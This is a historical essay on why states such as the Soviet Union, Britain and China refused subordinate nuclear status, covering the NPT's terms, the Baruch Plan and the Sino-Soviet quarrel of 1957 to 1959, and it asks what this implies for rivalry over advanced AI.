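# Why states refused subordinate status in nuclear nonproliferation bargains, and what that implies for advanced AI

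## What the nuclear bargains offered and what made one side junior

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945. From 1946 on, the states that led in nuclear technology tried to hold others back through secrecy and bargaining. They offered protection, or reactors and missiles, or (from 1968) a place in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to states that agreed to stay behind.

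The Soviet Union, China, France and India refused to accept a permanently inferior nuclear position in return for protection or technology, and built their own weapons. Britain, West Germany, Japan and many others accepted such terms. Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refuses to give up uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 to a few per cent for most reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons.

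Junior status here means an agreed position in which one state forgoes a capability, or depends on another state for it, while the other state keeps that capability without matching limits. Two neighbours that renounce the same weapon on the same terms are equals, so neither is junior. A state too poor to build a bomb is not junior either if it has made no agreement. The stronger state that offers the protection or technology is the patron. A state that accepts the offer is an acceptor, and one that turns it down is a refuser.

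### The treaty's terms

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India does not qualify because it first tested a device in 1974. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and they could do so only as non-nuclear-weapon states, according to Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*.

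Articles I and II are the core of the exchange. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive or make such weapons, or seek help in making them. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore give up only the right to share weapons that the other parties may not have at all. Because Article I bans help with manufacture only for non-nuclear-weapon states, the United States remains free to assist Britain.

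Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear work. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the material does not go into weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent duty and could keep to voluntary safeguards, as the Indian analyst A. Vinod Kumar stresses in *NPT@50* (2020), a critical history of the treaty. No party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards, so even a state that stayed out of the treaty must accept inspections if it wants to buy fuel from a party.

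Most of what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return is in Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination" and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article sets no quantities or timetable. It also does not mention enrichment, which is why Iran and its opponents can both appeal to it. Article V adds an offer that now looks odd. Some governments in the 1960s expected to use nuclear explosions for mining and earth-moving, and non-nuclear-weapon states were to receive the benefits cheaply, with no charge for research and development, but without owning the explosive devices.

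Article VI, the disarmament clause, is the weakest part of the exchange for the junior side. Each party agrees to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Kumar complains that this duty falls on all parties alike, though only five of them had arsenals to cut, and that it has no time limit. He is a partisan of the Indian case, but the text supports him on both points. The record since then is also poor. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a count of 12,241 warheads in nine states in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, which is far below the Cold War peak but nowhere near disarmament. Arms Control Association's *2026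 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the parties' periodic review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time running.

The classes also differ in their power to change the rules. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's board. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states therefore has a permanent veto, while other parties have one only when they are on the board.

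Article X originally set the treaty's term at twenty-five years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A state that joined in 1970 had thus accepted junior status for a generation, plus whatever extension a majority later chose. Article X also allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which other parties still contest, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the Iranian parliament was debating the same step. But a non-nuclear-weapon state that stays in the treaty cannot gain senior status, because the 1967 cutoff can be changed only by an amendment, which any of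 the five nuclear-weapon states can veto.

### Forgoing, depending and accepting inspection

The treaty puts all its junior members in one class, but junior status comes in three forms that cost a state different things.

One source of junior status was forgoing nuclear weapons, as Japan and West Germany did when they joined the NPT. This leaves a state with a gap in military power that it could close only with years of work, probably in view of its rivals.

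Another way to be junior is to depend on a patron for the weapon. Britain is the clearest case, though the treaty's categories hide this by counting it among the five nuclear-weapon states. It has its own warheads but relies on American-made missiles to carry them. A state in this position has real military power for as long as the supply lasts. Its particular danger is a cut-off, in which the patron withdraws technology, supply or access that the junior state relied on.

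The last is accepting inspections from which the patron is exempt. Inspection opens a state's nuclear industry to outsiders, though it takes away no weapons. It also makes the difference in rank visible, because inspectors have a right to enter the junior state but need an invitation to enter the patron's territory.

A state can accept several of these forms at once, or accept one and refuse another. West Germany renounced nuclear weapons, accepted inspection and depended on American weapons for its defence. Iran took on the duties to forgo weapons and accept safeguards when it joined the treaty. It has refused a further demand, that it give up a technology which other non-nuclear-weapon states use.

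### What a security guarantee promises

A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state, or to act on its behalf, if anyone attacks it or threatens it with nuclear weapons. A negative security assurance is a weaker promise, in which a nuclear-armed state says only that it will not use its own nuclear weapons against a state that has none. The two are easily confused, but a government that fears attack values a guarantee far more.

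Scott Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, explains why even the stronger promise is open to doubt. An ally with nuclear weapons protects a state by threatening to retaliate on its behalf. If the attacker also has nuclear weapons, carrying out that threat risks an attack on the ally's own cities. The protected state cannot test the promise before it needs it. Governments have therefore looked for signs that the ally would have little choice but to retaliate, such as the ally's troops on their soil or a say in how the ally would use its weapons.

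The NPT contains no security guarantee of either kind. Many of the states without nuclear weapons wanted one in the text, but according to Kumar, the United States and the Soviet Union kept it out and put assurances in a separate Security Council resolution, 255, a week after the General Assembly had approved the treaty. The omission still causes resentment. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's security committee, complains that the treaty has not "protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers". States that did get a firm promise of defence, such as West Germany and Japan, got it from an alliance with the United States, so for them the treaty was only one part of a larger bargain.

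### Sagan's three explanations

Whether a government accepts such a bargain depends on why it wanted nuclear weapons. Sagan set out three "models", or loose families of explanation, for why governments want them, challenging a near-consensus that the reason was always military threat.

In the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons because it faces a foreign threat it cannot meet any other way. Strong states build their own weapons, and weaker ones find a nuclear ally. States hold back when the threat fades or the ally is credible. On this view, the NPT is useful because each state would give up the bomb if it could be sure its neighbours had done so, and the disarmament talks promised in Article VI hardly matter, since they do not change anyone's safety.

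In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state. Laboratory staff want money and standing, parts of the military want a new mission, and politicians want votes. A foreign threat gives these groups a chance to push for the bomb. The state shows restraint when a different coalition takes power.

In the norms model, governments acquire nuclear weapons because they believe that a modern or great state has them. The weapons are symbols, closer to a flag or a national airline than to a tool. Sagan argues that a nuclear test brought prestige in the 1960s, but that by the 1990s, largely because of the NPT, prestige came from treaty membership. According to the status explanation, which is a version of this model, states seek or refuse weapons and treaties for the rank and equality these confer, beyond their security value.

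All three can fit the same event, so the quality of the evidence matters a good deal. Public speeches are the weakest evidence, because leaders have every reason to say that they acted for the nation's safety. Sagan also warns that scholars too often start from a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. Private papers are better, especially if they predate the decision and record who was present.

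South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the bombs were a response to a Soviet threat and the build-up of Cuban forces in Angola from 1975. But Sagan shows that research on nuclear devices began in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and that the prime minister approved construction in 1974, before the Cubans arrived. Officials in the programme said that nobody had consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. This is strong evidence that domestic interests started the programme. Sagan's account of its end is less secure, because a settlement over Angola and Namibia had already eased the nearest threat in 1988. He notes that de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, and infers that fear of a bomb in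 the hands of the African National Congress, then the main opposition movement, was critical.

Offering a state a guarantee is the closest thing to an experiment in these histories. If security is the motive, a credible offer should change the state's plans, and a doubtful one should lead it to bargain for something firmer. If domestic interests are the motive, the offer should make little difference. If rank is the motive, a firmer promise may even make things worse, because it deepens the dependence that the state resents. Another test is whether the state would have accepted the same limit had the patron accepted it too. If its government privately says yes, it objects to the inequality more than to the limit.

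Even this test would give the wrong idea of what India wanted if applied to only one episode. Sagan writes that after China's first nuclear test in 1964, Indian officials rejected bilateral guarantees as incompatible with non-alignment, their policy of joining neither Cold War bloc. But Kumar describes how the senior official L. K. Jha went to Moscow, London and Washington to seek guarantees and returned with nothing.

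Sagan grants that the security model, rather than either of his two alternatives, best explains the largest number of cases, but he concludes that different states built the bomb or abstained for different reasons. Later theorists have mostly refined the security model. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that only very powerful states, and weak ones without ironclad guarantees, decide that the bomb is essential to their security.

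### How few the refusals are

The famous cases are a biased sample, because states that refused made speeches and tested bombs, and much more has been written about them than about states that quietly signed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 25 or more nuclear-armed states. There are nine today. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea, and all but five of them joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. Even the four states that voted against the text at the United Nations in 1968 (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) later joined.

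That count exaggerates in the other direction, because most of those states could not have built a bomb and so gave up very little. Sagan cites an estimate from the 1990s that about thirty countries had the industry and the scientists to build one quickly. It is more useful to compare the refusers with the acceptors among those thirty. Sagan makes this comparison for Europe in the 1950s, where West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland all faced the Soviet Union and had reasons to doubt American protection, yet held back while France went ahead with a bomb. Any explanation of the French decision also has to account for those seven.

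Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems of the day and their successors, raises a similar question. If one state led in advanced AI, would its rivals accept permanent junior status in exchange for a share of the benefits or a security guarantee?

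## Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan and Britain's cut-off, 1943 to 1949

The United States was the only state with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949. The Soviet Union refused a public offer to put all atomic work under an international authority. Britain had signed a secret agreement with Washington in 1943 and expected to keep sharing in the work it had helped to start. Congress ended that sharing in 1946, and Britain then set out to build its own bomb.

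### Baruch's authority

Five weeks after Hiroshima, Henry Stimson warned in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that shutting the Soviet Union out would push it into a secret arms race, which had perhaps already begun. He guessed that the Soviets would master production of the bomb in four to twenty years, and they did so in just under four.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson prepared the American position with a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written for its lessons about AI, their Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was based on the view that inspectors could never reliably police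 national atomic industries. The consultants concluded that no state should run the dangerous parts of such an industry.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress liked him, presented an altered version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposes an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. With its licence, states could still run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and produce some power.

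This arrangement was meant to make cheating easy to spot. If only the Authority may lawfully run an enrichment plant, any other enrichment plant is a violation, and nobody has to guess what its owner intends.

Baruch also wanted violators punished with no possibility of a veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block a punishment, including its own. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that his automatic penalties went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Much of the argument at the United Nations was then about the veto, though Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, whatever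 the voting rule.

### Controls first, bombs last

The order of the steps mattered more. Acheson (1946) explained it in the letter sending the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* to the Secretary of State. The United States would release its knowledge in stages. Governments would first get enough to judge whether the scheme could work. Once the international agency existed, it would receive most of the remaining science, then industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and information on how to build a bomb only in the last stage. Physical control would follow the same order, from mines to plants to explosives.

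Acheson also said explicitly that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the agency opened, or on any particular date. The United States would decide that later, "in the light of all the facts of the world situation". Baruch promised that bomb manufacture would stop and that the United States would dispose of its existing bombs, but only after an adequate control system, including punishments, was in effect.

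Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would first have to open its territory to a uranium survey, and then hand over its mines and any dangerous plants. Its scientists could not lawfully work on a bomb, while the United States would keep its stockpile and could go on adding to it. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have bombs, factories and experienced designers, but the Soviet Union would have lost years of work and revealed where its uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could abort the process and lose little.

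Some of the American advantage would have outlasted the plan's final stage. Even after every bomb was destroyed, American scientists would still have known how to build another, while Soviet scientists would officially have learned how only through the Authority, if at all. The plan therefore offered the Soviet Union legal equality only after a period of subordinate status of unknown length.

Zaidi and Dafoe quote a complaint by Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Wallace objected that Washington was asking to see both before it decided whether to go on playing. His letter to Truman of 23 July 1946 (UC San Diego 1946) also points out that while the Americans talked of control, other nations could see them testing bombs at Bikini, building long-range bombers and seeking air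 bases across half the globe.

Baruch probably could not have offered a different sequence. According to a State Department record of an August 1946 meeting, he said that Senators Connally and Vandenberg had been "most emphatic on the need to proceed by stages", and the Senate would have had to approve any treaty. American forces were also leaving Europe while Soviet troops remained, so Washington would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls, according to a government history on OSTI.

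### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of Baruch's steps. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of his speech, he proposed that states ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws against violations within six. The veto would stay. Each government would therefore punish its own violators, and the United States would disarm before anyone had built a working system of inspection. Washington found this order as unacceptable as Moscow found Baruch's. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government expected a refusal and made the proposal for propaganda.

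Soviet cables from that autumn support them. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, discusses the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned the leadership that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested adding a call for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. The concession was a response to embarrassment in New York, and these exchanges do not address the terms on which Stalin would have given up a bomb.

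On 30 December 1946, ten states on the Commission voted for the report containing Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). By then Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority, but he still refused to give up the veto on sanctions. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan got no further.

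### Generous or not

In his letter accepting Baruch's resignation, Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", and there is a real case for that view. The United States had a monopoly, nobody was forcing it to share, and it was offering to come eventually under the same rules as everyone else. The Authority's plants were to be spread around the world, and other countries would have received the civilian benefits of a technology they had not paid to develop. No other country ever made a comparable offer from a position of monopoly.

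The ten votes are poor evidence, though. Most of the states that voted yes had no prospect of a bomb soon, so they were giving up little. Britain, which did have that prospect, voted for the plan on 30 December and decided to build its own bomb nine days later. Some delegates were also less impressed than the American newspapers were. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many of them privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

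Historians mostly doubt that a fairer plan would have made a difference. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes was enough to produce it. Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race, believed that he could catch up, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Moscow thought vital to its survival. The American administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and was also negotiating for show. Zaidi and Dafoe list Soviet acceptance of "junior status" among the distant alternatives that might have saved international control, and cite one historian's speculation that it could have happened if Stalin had died in late 1945. AI-governance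 researchers tend to take cautionary lessons from the failure, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

The plan also withheld knowledge, but this was less of an obstacle than it looked because Stalin already had much of it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, had passed the plutonium bomb's design to Soviet intelligence in 1945. The Soviet Union lacked uranium and factories, and the plan would have required it to surrender those first.

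Forty years later, Gromyko said that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" (quoted in Holloway), and that Stalin understood perfectly well that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but his account fits the dates. It leaves open whether Stalin objected to the limit or to its inequality, since each leader assumed that the other would keep the bomb and neither ever tested an equal and verifiable ban. I therefore think the evidence is too weak to conclude that the order of steps caused the refusal.

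American officials saw little need to improve the offer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. As late as 1948 he compared the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners.

### Britain loses its partner

Britain's claim on the bomb was older than the American project. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a weapon. As a result, Britain began a bomb programme and pressed the Americans to take the idea seriously. By early 1943 the American effort was far larger, and its managers had begun to restrict what they told the British.

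Churchill and Roosevelt settled the quarrel in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed to pool their work. Neither would use the bomb against the other, and neither would use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. Britain therefore had a veto on American use of the weapon. In exchange, Churchill let the American president decide Britain's share of any post-war industrial benefits. British scientists moved to the United States, and Britain put off building production plants. A year later the two leaders agreed privately that cooperation should continue after Japan's defeat.

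Both agreements were secret promises between heads of government, and Congress had approved neither. Roosevelt died in April 1945. In November Truman signed a short statement promising "full and effective" cooperation, but by the following spring his officials were resisting British requests for help building plants.

Congress then restricted Britain's access by law. In February 1946 Truman (1946) had pressed Senator Brien McMahon for atomic legislation "with utmost speed", mainly to settle who would control the programme at home. While McMahon's committee worked on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators tightened the secrecy provisions. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, the House by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The McMahon Act barred the exchange of information with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until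 Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It made no exception for Britain, whose access now depended on Baruch's negotiations in New York, which failed.

Congress cut off Britain, a trusted ally, almost incidentally, for reasons to do with Soviet spies and domestic control. Members were not punishing Britain, and few would have called Britain a rival. Acheson's committee had even left Britain and Canada out of its doubts about whether other countries could build a bomb quickly. Most members of Congress did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed, and Britain had no way to enforce it. The president did not fight the cut-off on Britain's behalf.

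### Bevin's argument

In October 1946 a small group of British ministers met to discuss a costly uranium enrichment plant. The economic ministers opposed it because Britain was short of money and dollars. According to Michael Perrin, an official at the meeting, Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, arrived late and won support for the plant. Bevin said he did not want any future Foreign Secretary to be talked to by an American Secretary of State as he had just been, and that Britain must have the bomb, whatever it cost, with a Union Jack on top of it. Perrin told this story decades later, so he may not have recalled Bevin's exact words.

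A committee of six ministers, which did not include the main sceptics, decided on 8 January 1947 to make a bomb. The minutes record a more restrained version of Bevin's case. He argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, that other countries might well develop the weapon, and that Britain should therefore build its own unless an effective international system prohibited it for everyone. This is about the closest anyone in the period came to saying privately that their state would accept a limit if its patron did too. But Bevin gave up nothing by saying so, because the Soviet abstention a week earlier had already made such a system unlikely.

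Fear for Britain's safety also supported the decision to build a bomb. In January 1947 there was no Atlantic alliance and no American promise to defend Britain. Britain also had people who had learned how to make a bomb during the war, including William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos and went on to lead the design. The cut-off made the British project slower and more expensive, but Britain kept their expertise.

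Washington reopened the question, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information, which proved disappointing. In 1949 the Americans offered to supply American-made bombs if Britain would curtail its own programme. Most of the bombs would stay in North America until war, but Britain would have had usable weapons years earlier than it did through its own programme. The Chiefs of Staff rejected the offer because they thought a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon. They proposed instead to limit the British programme in return for American bombs. The talks collapsed after the British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, and the Americans restored full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could also build a hydrogen bomb.

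## China's break with its Soviet patron, 1957 to 1964

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build an atomic bomb, but it withdrew that help within three years. During that time, the two governments quarrelled over who would own a radio station and a submarine fleet on the Chinese coast. Both kept private records of the quarrel, so historians know more about China's refusal of junior status than about most other such refusals.

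### Soviet help and its limits

The Soviet Union offered China protection before it offered technology. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao Zedong, the leader of China's new communist government, a film of the first Soviet atomic test. The alliance treaty that followed committed each country to help the other with all the means at its disposal if a third country invaded. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), which draws on Chinese archives, Mao's visit strengthened his resolve to have his own bomb and not rely on Stalin's. When Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, came to Beijing in October 1954, Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev answered that Soviet weapons already protected China and that the money would do more good in its economy. He offered a small research reactor instead.

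Mao accepted the reactor but still pursued a bomb, and on 15 January 1955 the party leadership approved a weapons programme. Mao told the meeting that China must succeed now that it had Soviet help, and that it could also succeed alone. That winter China was in a crisis with the United States over islands held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan, and Washington threatened a nuclear attack.

For two more years Khrushchev's government avoided almost anything military. In 1956 it offered to train fifty Chinese students in missile engineering, which left Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the missile programme, "very disappointed". In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated a group of rivals in the leadership and sent an envoy to Beijing to ask for Mao's backing. Mao gave it, and before the end of July Soviet officials said they would help with new weapons. Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev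 was repaying a political debt. An earlier historian, Victor Gobarev, attributed the decision to Khrushchev's faith in world revolution. The timing supports Shen and Xia's explanation, because Khrushchev had also needed Mao's support in a struggle at home when he offered the reactor in 1954.

Under the agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that an enrichment plant processes. It also promised sample missiles and help with designing a test site. The first R-2 missiles arrived by train that December, and 103 specialists came to teach Chinese soldiers how to use them. The Soviet Union had 2,419 specialists working in China in all fields early in 1958, according to *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*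 (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024). Estimates for the nuclear programme alone range from 640, in Russian sources, to more than 1,000, as a former Chinese vice-minister recalled.

Soviet help was limited in ways that kept China behind. Soviet specialists could lecture only on the 1951 bomb design, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a newer one. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2 missile, an improved version of the wartime German V-2. Moscow declined to share technical material on nuclear-powered submarines and did not transfer the diffusion barrier, a critical part of a uranium enrichment plant. Nie thought the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment while the Soviet Union stayed well ahead. Khrushchev later claimed he had kept no secrets from the Chinese, which Shen and Xia call an exaggeration.

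### The radio station

On 18 April 1958 Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, wrote to his Chinese counterpart, Peng Dehuai, proposing that the two countries build a long-wave radio station in China and that Moscow pay 70 per cent. The Soviet navy wanted the station to command its submarines in the Pacific. Peng later gave the total cost as 110 million roubles, 70 million from Moscow and 40 million from Beijing.

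The Chinese leaders objected to the Soviet share in the station, not to the station itself, an idea their own officers had raised in November 1957. On 5 June, Peng Dehuai told the leadership that the Soviet side still insisted on joint investment. He suggested letting Soviet experts start the technical work and settling the station's funding and operation later (*Report, Peng Dehuai to Mao Zedong and the CCP Central Committee*, 1958). Mao approved the plan but ruled out any Soviet payment (*Remarks, Mao Zedong, Concerning the Soviet Request*, 1958). China would pay cash for any Soviet equipment it needed, and the two countries could share the finished station under an intergovernmental agreement.

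Peng sent this answer to Moscow on 12 June, and on 11 July the Soviet side replied with a draft treaty that still provided for joint construction and management. China was far poorer than the Soviet Union and did not yet have a submarine fleet that needed such a station, but it was offering to pay the full cost of a facility that the Soviet navy had wanted first, and to let that navy use it.

### The joint fleet

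On 28 June Premier Zhou Enlai asked Khrushchev for help in building up the Chinese navy, including submarines. Khrushchev was then scrapping much of his own surface fleet. He believed that submarines with missiles were the naval weapon of the future, but Soviet submarines had trouble reaching the open ocean unobserved from Murmansk or Vladivostok. China had a long coast with good harbours. Khrushchev gave an oral message, rather than a letter, to Pavel Yudin, the Soviet ambassador to China, who was in Moscow on leave.

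Yudin saw Mao on the evening of 21 July, and the meeting went well until Yudin raised the navy. He proposed that the two countries build a joint fleet, split equally between them, with bases in ports along the Chinese coast. Mao asked who would be in charge of it, and Yudin did not know. Mao then asked whether China would be in charge with Soviet help, or whether Moscow would help only if China agreed to joint management.

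The next morning Mao called Yudin back and lectured him for five hours. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958), he asked sarcastically whether the two countries should also run China's army, industry, agriculture and schools together. He said Soviet advisers were welcome to help build a navy, but Soviet half-ownership was a "political issue". China would eventually build its own flotilla, so it was not in its interest to "play a minor role". If Moscow attached even one political condition to the submarines, China would do without them. When Peng brought up the radio station, Mao told Yudin it was the same kind of request.

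Mao's terms for wartime were different. Soviet forces could use all of China's ports and bases, and Chinese forces could operate from Soviet ones, including Vladivostok. Each army would serve under the host country's command, although Mao added that Chinese troops in the Soviet Union would take Soviet orders only while they did not outnumber the Soviet army there. He wanted the Chinese right of entry in writing even if China never used it, because it concerned "the issue of equality". He was therefore willing to agree in advance to let Soviet forces onto Chinese territory, provided that the right was mutual and that China owned and controlled its own bases in peacetime.

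Most of the lecture was about the past. Stalin had set up four jointly owned companies in China and held a naval base at Port Arthur. Mao said that Stalin had also treated Manchuria and Xinjiang as a Soviet sphere of influence and had opposed the Chinese revolution at its most critical point. Khrushchev had won Mao's trust by closing the companies and giving back the base, but Mao said that Khrushchev was now adopting Stalin's policies.

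Some of the anger was probably for effect. Mao told Yudin to report his words without polishing them, to make Khrushchev uneasy, and he had arranged for a tape recorder, which failed. Yudin thought the Chinese leaders had gathered complaints in advance. But Zhou interrupted to say that the whole Politburo agreed with Mao, and Mao also told his doctor in private that the Soviets wanted "to control us".

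Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July and blamed Ambassador Yudin. According to the Soviet record, *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1958), he told Mao that nobody in Moscow had ever thought of a joint fleet and that two countries could not command one fleet. He said Yudin knew nothing about navies and had garbled a simple invitation to talks, and he took part of the blame for choosing him as the messenger. Mao replied that Yudin had spoken of a joint fleet repeatedly, in front of witnesses, and had merely changed the phrase to "joint construction" in a third meeting. Yudin could not defend himself, because a spasm of the blood vessels in his brain that morning had left him partly paralysed.

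Khrushchev's excuse is partly believable. Pantsov and Pivovarov found that the Soviet leadership's papers from mid-July mention only an exchange of views on building up the fleet, and no record survives of what he told Yudin in private. But they think he lied in the conversation where he gave this excuse, when he said he had not seen Malinovsky's letter about the station. He also admitted telling Yudin that China's coast would be a good place from which to wage submarine war on America. In his memoirs he recalled that the Soviet leaders had wanted a submarine base on the Chinese coast and would have offered China one on the Arctic Ocean in exchange. So even an accurate message would probably have offended Mao, though perhaps less than the proposal for a fifty-fifty fleet did.

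Mao won on both points. Khrushchev agreed to state on record that there would be no joint fleet, and he accepted that China would own the station. When he kept pressing Mao to take a Soviet loan for it, Mao said that if Moscow insisted on helping, China would not build the station at all. On 3 August the two defence ministers signed an agreement on Chinese terms.

China kept accepting Soviet aid after this. In February 1959 it signed an agreement to buy plans and equipment for five types of naval vessel and two types of missile, with the right to manufacture them. Mao resented Moscow's continued refusal to help with nuclear-powered submarines, but he accepted the other aid because Moscow no longer asked for a share in the fleet. He had told Yudin the previous July that China needed Soviet aid and would not send the specialists home. The quarrel over ownership therefore took place while the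 alliance still worked, two years before Khrushchev recalled the specialists.

### The cut-off

Khrushchev, for his part, complained that China was reckless. Later that summer, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island near the mainland, and Mao had not told him beforehand. The crisis forced Khrushchev to declare publicly, twice, that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China. Roland Timerbaev, a former Soviet diplomat, later wrote that Khrushchev ended the nuclear help because he feared that China would drag him into a war with the United States.

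A dispute over an American missile worsened relations. During the air fighting, a new Sidewinder landed in China without exploding, and Soviet advisers asked for it. The Chinese stalled for months, then handed it over without the sensor that guided it to its target. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of materials on the R-12, a medium-range Soviet missile. His officials also delayed the promised model of the bomb, first asking the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it and then objecting to the storeroom's security. According to a recollection that a Russian journal published in 1996, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send it.

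On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leaders wrote to Beijing that they would not send the model bomb and design data for now. Their stated reason, in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), was that the Geneva talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban might collapse if the West learned that Moscow was giving China a bomb. They argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, because it would need at least two years to make its own nuclear material. They ended by repeating Khrushchev's 1954 promise that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every socialist country in a war.

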